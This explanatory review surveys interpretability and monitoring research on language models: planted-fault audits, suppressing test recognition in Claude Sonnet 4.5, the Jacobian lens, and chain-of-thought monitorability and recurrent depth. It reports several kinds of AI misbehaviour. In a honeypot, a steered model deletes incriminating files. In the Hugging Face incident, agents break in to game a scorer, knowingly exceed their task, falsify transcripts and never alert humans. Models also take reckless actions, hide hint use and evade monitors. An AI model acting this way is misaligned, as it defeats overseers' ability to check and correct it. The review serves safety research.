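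Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of Pando's models by a less damaging method, then applied the logit lens, which lists the words that a model's activations favour partway through the network. The hidden rule tended to become easier to identify in the models whose general abilities recovered most. So a tool's scores on planted faults may be too high or too low as estimates of how well it would do on real ones, though the experiments on realistic training suggest that they are more often too high.

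This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and uses a method that would find it 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still 4.5 per cent (0.1 × 0.42 divided by 0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9). With a detection rate of 22 per cent, the average for the hardest models, it falls only to 8 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for faults that weren't planted, because researchers can't count the real faults that auditors have missed.

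## Examinations of models in use

Nobody deliberately plants the faults in the models that companies sell, so developers who look inside one have no list of known faults to compare with their findings. They can check only whether a finding fits the model's behaviour, and whether the behaviour changes when they interfere with what they found. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an early and unusually detailed examination of this kind. A system card is the report that an AI company publishes when it releases a model.

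Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 often detected that researchers were testing it. This made its good results hard to interpret, because the model might have been behaving better or only detecting more of the tests.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic's researchers tested models in 100 invented situations, called honeypots, in which a model could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. But in more than 80 per cent of the situations, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

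To find what had changed during training, the researchers first ran sparse autoencoders on copies of the model from different stages. Several features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Two features for harmful or misaligned AI characters had become less active, which suggests that the model had really improved as well.

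They also exaggerated the difference between the old model and the new one. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers replaced the new model's scores with

new + α(new − old).

In an invented example, the word "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, and the only other candidate word scores 4 in both. The probability of "test" is therefore 5 per cent in the old model and 12 per cent in the new one. Setting α = 1 adds the difference between the models' scores to the new score, which raises the score of "test" to 3 and its probability to 27 per cent. When the researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the resulting text mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one case it identified a test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned, so Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without mentioning them.

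To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed it by steering the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests, one at a time. Ten of the directions were autoencoder features. The researchers computed the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

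| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before suppression | Misbehaviour before suppression | Misbehaviour after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot test, the model learns from company emails that a scan may reveal its own misconduct, and that it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them and did not mention being tested. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its activations associated with being tested, it deleted them. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the altered model deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when a model misbehaves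 without steering, so it may have deleted them only because the steering impaired its reasoning.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features with equal strength. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, which is good evidence that the misbehaviour didn't come from general damage. The control is less convincing for the four directions made by subtraction, because the researchers hadn't given those the same strength. The sabotage result is weak because, even if suppression made no difference, three failures scattered at random over two sets of 50 runs would all fall in the suppressed set about 12 per cent of the time.

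It is also unclear what the researchers removed. A direction might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't exclude it, and it seems more worrying for "rationalism and AI safety" than for "fictional". Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" could also make a model less wary of suspicious requests in general. In longer simulated conversations, where this feature had some of the strongest effects, the model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and it did not begin to pursue harmful aims of its own.

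An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often under the same treatment, and with some directions it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. The final version never misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model's behavior improved over training partly because it learned to recognize tests and partly for unrelated reasons. This seems reasonable, though the size of each part remains unknown.

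The researchers also checked whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with them. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier version, ten for each honeypot, and tried to predict misbehaviour from the features' activity. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak. So the features are somewhat related to the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain only a small part of why it misbehaves in some responses and not others.

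A model could produce these results without scheming. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles. A real situation would offer no such reminder, so the tests would still overstate how well the model behaves in use. Anthropic also accepts that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and that researchers need more realistic tests.

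### From an experiment to a routine check

The same problem soon led Anthropic to withhold full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail or murder, according to a passage from the system card that Willison quotes. The model had often written that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoder features as tools in its safety assessment. Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* says that internal and external analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Internal evidence thus helped to correct the reassuring conclusion that the drop in remarks would normally support. Thezvi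 predicts that later models will distinguish tests better and mention them less, which would make counts of such remarks steadily less useful.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring activations for signs of deception and recognition of tests, and the card for Opus 4.7 repeated the exercise. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. If that is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough, because it already represents them as forbidden and takes them anyway. A developer who saw only the actions might have thought the model didn't know they were forbidden. But this evidence calls for the same caution as a feature for lying, because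 a model can represent the idea of breaking a rule without that idea affecting what it does.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It also objects that the AI systems judging the results come largely from the same family as the model being tested. The judges may therefore agree because they share assumptions, and adding a second judge helps little if it misses the same failures as the first.

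These examinations have clearly changed how Anthropic interprets its tests, but it is much less clear that they have changed which models it releases. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it reported that the model's good conduct partly depended on recognising tests. It released the model because the evidence as a whole still suggested that it was very trustworthy. Outsiders would also have trouble learning that a company had abandoned a model because of something in its activations. Companies usually write system cards for models they have decided to release, so an abandoned model might never have one.

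Other companies have also examined commercial models, but the cases differ. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o that it had deliberately made misaligned. To explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, Google DeepMind read the model's written reasoning and changed the instructions. Most of the detailed evidence from models' activations before release therefore comes from Anthropic, which chooses the models, directions and results to report. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they don't have the weights.

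### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers can suppress the direction that represents tests in a model's activations only if they already suspect that tests matter. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a method that doesn't require such a suspicion. It aims to read from a model's activations whatever the model is ready to put into words, including words it never writes.

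Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activations h at one layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the activations at the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average the answer over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

The model normally computes a score for each word by multiplying its final activations by a fixed table of numbers, W. Apart from a rescaling step, the product WJh therefore shows how strongly the earlier layer's activations dispose the model to output each word, now or later.

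Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to output a word from an effect that depends on one text. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in three texts. The average is 0.6, so the lens associates that direction with "spider". If a change in another direction shifts the score by 1.2, −0.9 and −0.3, the average is zero and the lens does not associate that direction with the word.

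Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction. The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Unlike the tools that turn activations into sentences, the lens does not use a second model that could invent plausible details. However, it produces only a list of words, which a researcher still has to interpret.

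Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small part of the activations works like a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run outside awareness, while a limited store of information is available to all of them for reasoning and speech.

One of their experiments used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

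The ant direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, 6. To check, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network, typically by about 17 per cent of its depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

The researchers also tested whether activations outside the J-space played the same role. They built a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed. This is the strongest evidence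 in the study, because it compares two parts of the same concept's direction.

Only some of what the model does depends on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language was available for both tasks, and only the question about authors relied on the J-space.

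Removing the ten most active word directions at each position left Sonnet 4.5 able to classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but made it much worse at translation, summaries and questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text instead of holding them in the J-space.

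In its plain-language account, Anthropic says that a model without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" and that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. Both statements simplify the results. Many of the affected abilities declined without disappearing, and performance also fell on TriviaQA, a quiz that consists largely of factual questions.

### Thoughts that stay off the page

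The lens is interesting for safety because it can show words that a model doesn't write. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing down the calculation. As it copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the model's output didn't express them. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model apparently recognised a test, and removing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour. This agrees with the earlier experiments on Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't independently confirm them, because the same company studied the same model.

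The lens also produced relevant words in two models with planted faults. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. However, the test was not blind, and an investigator couldn't tell from "trick" alone whether the model was planning a trick or had merely recognised one.

The researchers also based a training method on this theory. If a model reasons with the things it is ready to say, training it to say different things should change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they seem to have caused it.

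The lens has gaps. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so it can miss an idea that takes a phrase to express. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Swapping one number word for another often failed, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't capture how it represents them. So a developer who finds nothing alarming in the J-space can't conclude that the model has no alarming plans.

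Much of the controversy is about the comparison with the brain. Global workspace theory describes separate processors that compete to enter a workspace, which sends information back to them in loops. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no clearly separate processors and passes information forward through its layers. The theory also holds that entry to the workspace is sudden in the brain, an effect called ignition. When the researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend in proportion, while the layers from about 38 per cent of the way through settled on one country. The researchers consider it unclear whether this matches ignition in the brain.

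Anthropic sought outside opinions on the study. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, as neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that while they corresponded with an Anthropic researcher, the company was still revising its report, partly in response to their queries. Such review can expose weak arguments and missing experiments, but it does not replicate the study's results.

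Gurnee and colleagues use the word "conscious" in their title but take no position on whether a model has experiences. One of their results shows why a model's descriptions of itself can't settle the question. Removing part of the J-space made Claude models use flat, mechanical language to describe both their own "experience" and a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space therefore helps a model write about experience, whether that experience is attributed to the model or to someone else.

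The lens would be useful for safety if its words predicted what models do, even if the comparison with the brain failed completely. Researchers outside Anthropic can't check the results for Claude, but they can test whether the words predict what open models do, and the website Neuronpedia already shows readings from some of those models.

### Explaining an attack afterwards

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and developers needed an explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

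METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission. About 1,200 agents had communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

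Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the solutions more securely would remove one reason for another attack, but it would do little to stop agents that look for a way to deceive a scorer.

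This ranking of motives is less well supported than the events themselves. METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 had both interests. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR adds that the two were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. The early account was therefore more incomplete than false.

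METR could be more confident that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but they rarely stopped. One agent's reasoning was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to help the others, which a simple desire for a high score doesn't explain.

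All of this comes from what the agents wrote, which may not fully explain why they acted. OpenAI had deactivated and locked away the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR could not run it. With a working copy, investigators could have changed the agents' instructions to see whether they still attacked, much as Google DeepMind did with Gemini, or looked for the supposed motive in the model's activations.

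The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model accounted for the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers. The copies made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the copies lied, but doubts it would have noticed if they had. The records also had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

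OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader blames OpenAI for the terms and wants investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

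METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate how the motives behind the worst ones arose from training. METR's inquiry could not do this because the agreed questions covered only what the agents did and what reasons they gave. To learn how the agents came to have those reasons, investigators would need the model, its earlier versions and its training data.

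## Models made to be readable

METR could say something about the motives of OpenAI's agents mainly because the agents had written out their reasoning in English. Developers can also design a system to be more readable from the start. How readable they can make it depends on how much accuracy or computing power they are willing to give up.

### Simple models for serious decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people in fields such as medicine and criminal justice should use readable models, rather than use opaque ones and then try to explain them.

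Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need readmission soon after they go home. It gives each patient 3 points for another admission in the past six months, 2 for being over 75 and 1 for living alone, and sends a nurse to anyone with at least 4. If a doctor discovers that a patient's earlier admission belongs to someone else with the same name, she can subtract 3 points and see whether the decision changes. If the hospital instead used a neural network and a second program to explain it, the explanations might match the network's reasons for 95 patients in 100, and the doctor would not know whether her patient was one of the other five.

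*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that researchers developed machine learning mainly for tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online adverts, where a single error matters little. It argues that people probably never need a black box for a high-stakes decision, and that most never try to build a readable alternative. In one of its examples, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a company's proprietary black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires.

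The argument is strongest for data in tables, such as medical or court records, because each column means something to the people who use it. Text has no such columns. Suppose a readable model scores film reviews by adding up a number for each word: 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −1 for "not". "Not good" scores 1 and "not bad" scores −3, so the model gets both wrong. Its designers could add a number for every pair of words, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a word's meaning can depend on another word several sentences earlier.

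*The Secrets of Machine Learning* recommends aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the black box. Nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a large language model at working with text, but the recommendation is still a good reason not to use a language model where a table of points would work.

### Encouraging neurons to specialise

Anyone can make a neural network readable by replacing it with a simple formula, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, point out, but it would probably perform very badly. Their team at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret without losing performance. They changed the function that turns each neuron's total into its activation. The usual functions treat every neuron separately, while theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

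SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Here x lists the neurons' totals, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1, with the largest totals getting the largest shares. If one neuron has a total of 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps an activation of about 3.8. If all four have a total of 1, each gets a quarter share and an activation of 0.25. A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore keeps almost all of its strength, while one spread over several shrinks, which favors networks where features have their own neurons.

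This change alone made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters by adding a step that rescales the layer's activations.

To test whether the neurons had become clearer, some of the researchers read passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing whether its model used the new function. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the neuron's strongest activations. In all but the largest models, they succeeded for about 60 per cent of neurons with the new function and 35 per cent without it. In the largest, they succeeded for 42 and 33 per cent. They tested 60 neurons from each model, so the difference in the largest was between 25 neurons and 20, which could easily be due to chance.

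The new function did help the researchers explore the models. They had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models, but in models with the new function they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

However, the rescaling step can enlarge the features that the competition had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the network carries some features in small activations spread over many neurons, so that making certain features easier to read may have hidden others. They also lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. Designing a network to have clear strong activations may not make the weak ones any clearer.

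### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simplified the connections between neurons instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron was connected to only a few other parts of the model. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark.

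For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. They required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

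The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model reaches the end of the quoted text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the model closes with a single or double mark.

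A second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. Two are needed when one list sits inside another. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 symbols averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 20 symbols with no new opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model incorrectly writes only one.

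Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. They also fooled it by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so this finding also applied to models that nobody had made readable. This is good evidence that understanding a model's mechanism can reveal errors before anyone tests for them, though the task was very simple.

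The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these circuits were not fully separate from the rest of the network. The six channels in the bracket circuit had 283 connections to other parts of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without knowing which task to look for.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

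Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to imitate the ordinary one, and trained "bridges" to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse counterparts only for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything a model does.

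*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the idea to single weights. It found explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues report that neurons in ordinary networks are already a good basis for tracing circuits. If they are right, developers might get some of the benefit without redesigning their models.

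### Why reasoning in words can be informative

Writing out its reasoning makes a model more capable, unlike sparse weights, which make it less capable for the compute it uses. GPT-5.1, for example, did far worse on the South Korean exam when it had to answer immediately. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is therefore the one readable part that many leading models already have.

In a transformer, information for each word passes up through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer can return to the first only through the text the model has written. From this, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of steps must pass through the chain of thought. Suppose a network can do four calculations in a row in one pass through its layers. A problem with 20 calculations, each of which needs the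 result of the last, takes at least five passes, so the model has to write something down between them.

The position paper has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They expect a model's chain of thought to be readable by default, because models learn to write from human text. If the most dangerous acts, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, need long planning, a monitor could find the plan in the text. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o check a more advanced model's programming work for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how the work is scored. GPT-4o caught reward hacking far more often when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

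However, the argument covers only reasoning that is too long for the model to do in its activations. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and that tendency could change. Even on a hard task, the incriminating step could be short enough for the model to do without writing it down, much as Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 in its activations while copying an unrelated sentence. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the chain of thought only in addition to other methods.

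### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a chain of thought leaves out an important influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with an added remark that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether it acknowledges this in its chain of thought.

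In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models usually don't mention such hints when they use them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Anyone who read Claude's reasoning to learn why it had changed its answer would therefore usually have missed the hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its false account of its addition after it had answered, but these models left the hint out of the reasoning that led to their answers.

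These percentages don't show how much of a model's reasoning is false in general. Some switches would have happened without the hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer in 20 per cent of cases with the hint, and in 5 per cent when researchers asked again without it, about a quarter of its switches would have nothing to do with the hint. Korbak and colleagues also object that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning it merely tends to write down.

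*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for that answer, and those arguments might then lead it to give the answer. The text would include the arguments that led to the answer but not why the model looked for them. That may be a reasonable defence of the reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't help a monitor that has to detect the professor's influence.

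Other researchers alter a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts experiments that cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a mistake in the third step changes the answer, the model was probably using that step. The paper also cites a finding that reasoning models describe their reasoning substantially more faithfully than models not trained to reason, though that study used only one kind of hint.

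For safety, a chain of thought has to be monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters, but it doesn't have to be a complete account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of monitorability: legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A chain of thought could have only one of these, for example if it contains the needed reasoning in private shorthand, or if it is a readable summary that omits the decisive step.

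### How training can make reasoning less readable

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer, whatever the reasoning looks like. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning can then contain things that would be penalised in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. But this training doesn't reward clear English, so if a model solves problems better in a notation that people can't follow, further training could favour that notation.

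Training the reasoning directly is riskier. Suppose a model writes "let's cheat" before copying the expected test results into its code. If its developers penalise that phrase, they reward the model equally for giving up cheating and for cheating without saying so. Even if they judge only the final answers, training the answers to look respectable may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

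OpenAI says it aims to keep the automated graders used in training from seeing the chain of thought, but a company can fail at this by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's admission that a technical error in training Claude Mythos exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the system that calculated rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nobody has shown how much this changed what the models write, but investigators can't assume that the models' reasoning developed without pressure to look good.

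OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that ordinary training caused no meaningful loss of monitorability on average at the scale then in use, although on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned less, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A company could choose to accept it, but would have to give up some of the speed that customers want.

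### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning outside the text

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

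Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others. In one of these, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a justification that seemed independent of that opinion, much as in the earlier hint experiments. Astra's final answers in this setting mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor should read the answers as well as the reasoning.

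OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, though there was no sign that it hid reasoning in code.

A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks. But the number of flags depends on what the monitors can detect as well as on what the model does. If two models each misbehave ten times and the monitors catch eight cases from the first and four from the second, the second gets half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests of Astra's behaviour are therefore important to its case. The company says it won't let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

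Astra may also be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes its use of recurrent depth, a method that saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. In a recurrent-depth model, activations pass through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next word. Korbak and colleagues had identified such designs as a threat in 2025, because a model that can do more steps in its activations needs to write down fewer of them.

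Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure, originally from Google DeepMind, of roughly the longest series of steps a model can take without putting anything into readable text. For example, if a model with 60 layers sends activations through 40 of them three times, the series grows from 60 steps to 20 + 3 × 40 = 140. If the model could keep looping without writing anything, the series would have no limit.

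*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that Astra's hidden depth is bounded, because the model doesn't build up an unlimited hidden memory over a whole task and repeating the same layers eventually stops helping. It also argues that OpenAI has probably kept the depth close to that of existing models, and reports that a clarification from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, eased the worst fears. An informal test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives some reason for doubt. Models had to track a variable through a series of additions without writing any reasoning, and Astra could handle series about four times as long as Sol could before its success rate fell to 50 per cent. The test's author acknowledges that this doesn't prove anything by itself, since better training might also have improved Astra's performance.

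Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the decline in monitorability comes from the architecture and how much comes from models learning to write down less of their reasoning. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to publish regular, externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Scientists outside the companies could then judge whether a gain in efficiency was worth the loss of readable reasoning.

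## Attempts to teach people what a machine has learned

Researchers can make a machine easier to follow by giving it sparse weights or having it write out its reasoning, or they can teach people enough to follow the machine as it is. A person taught this way would be able to do what the machine does, whether or not they could put it into words, much as a baker's apprentice learns to do what the baker does.

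Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues draw two overlapping circles, one for what people know and one for what a machine has learned. Most interpretability research stays in the overlap, because it searches a network for concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not, and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

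AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless showed that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that such concepts became harder to read in the deeper layers of another strong chess network, so a machine may play partly by ideas that people lack.

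### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search, which explores those moves and the likely replies several moves ahead. The program then plays the move with the best prospects. The search therefore produces one preferred line of play and other, rejected lines.

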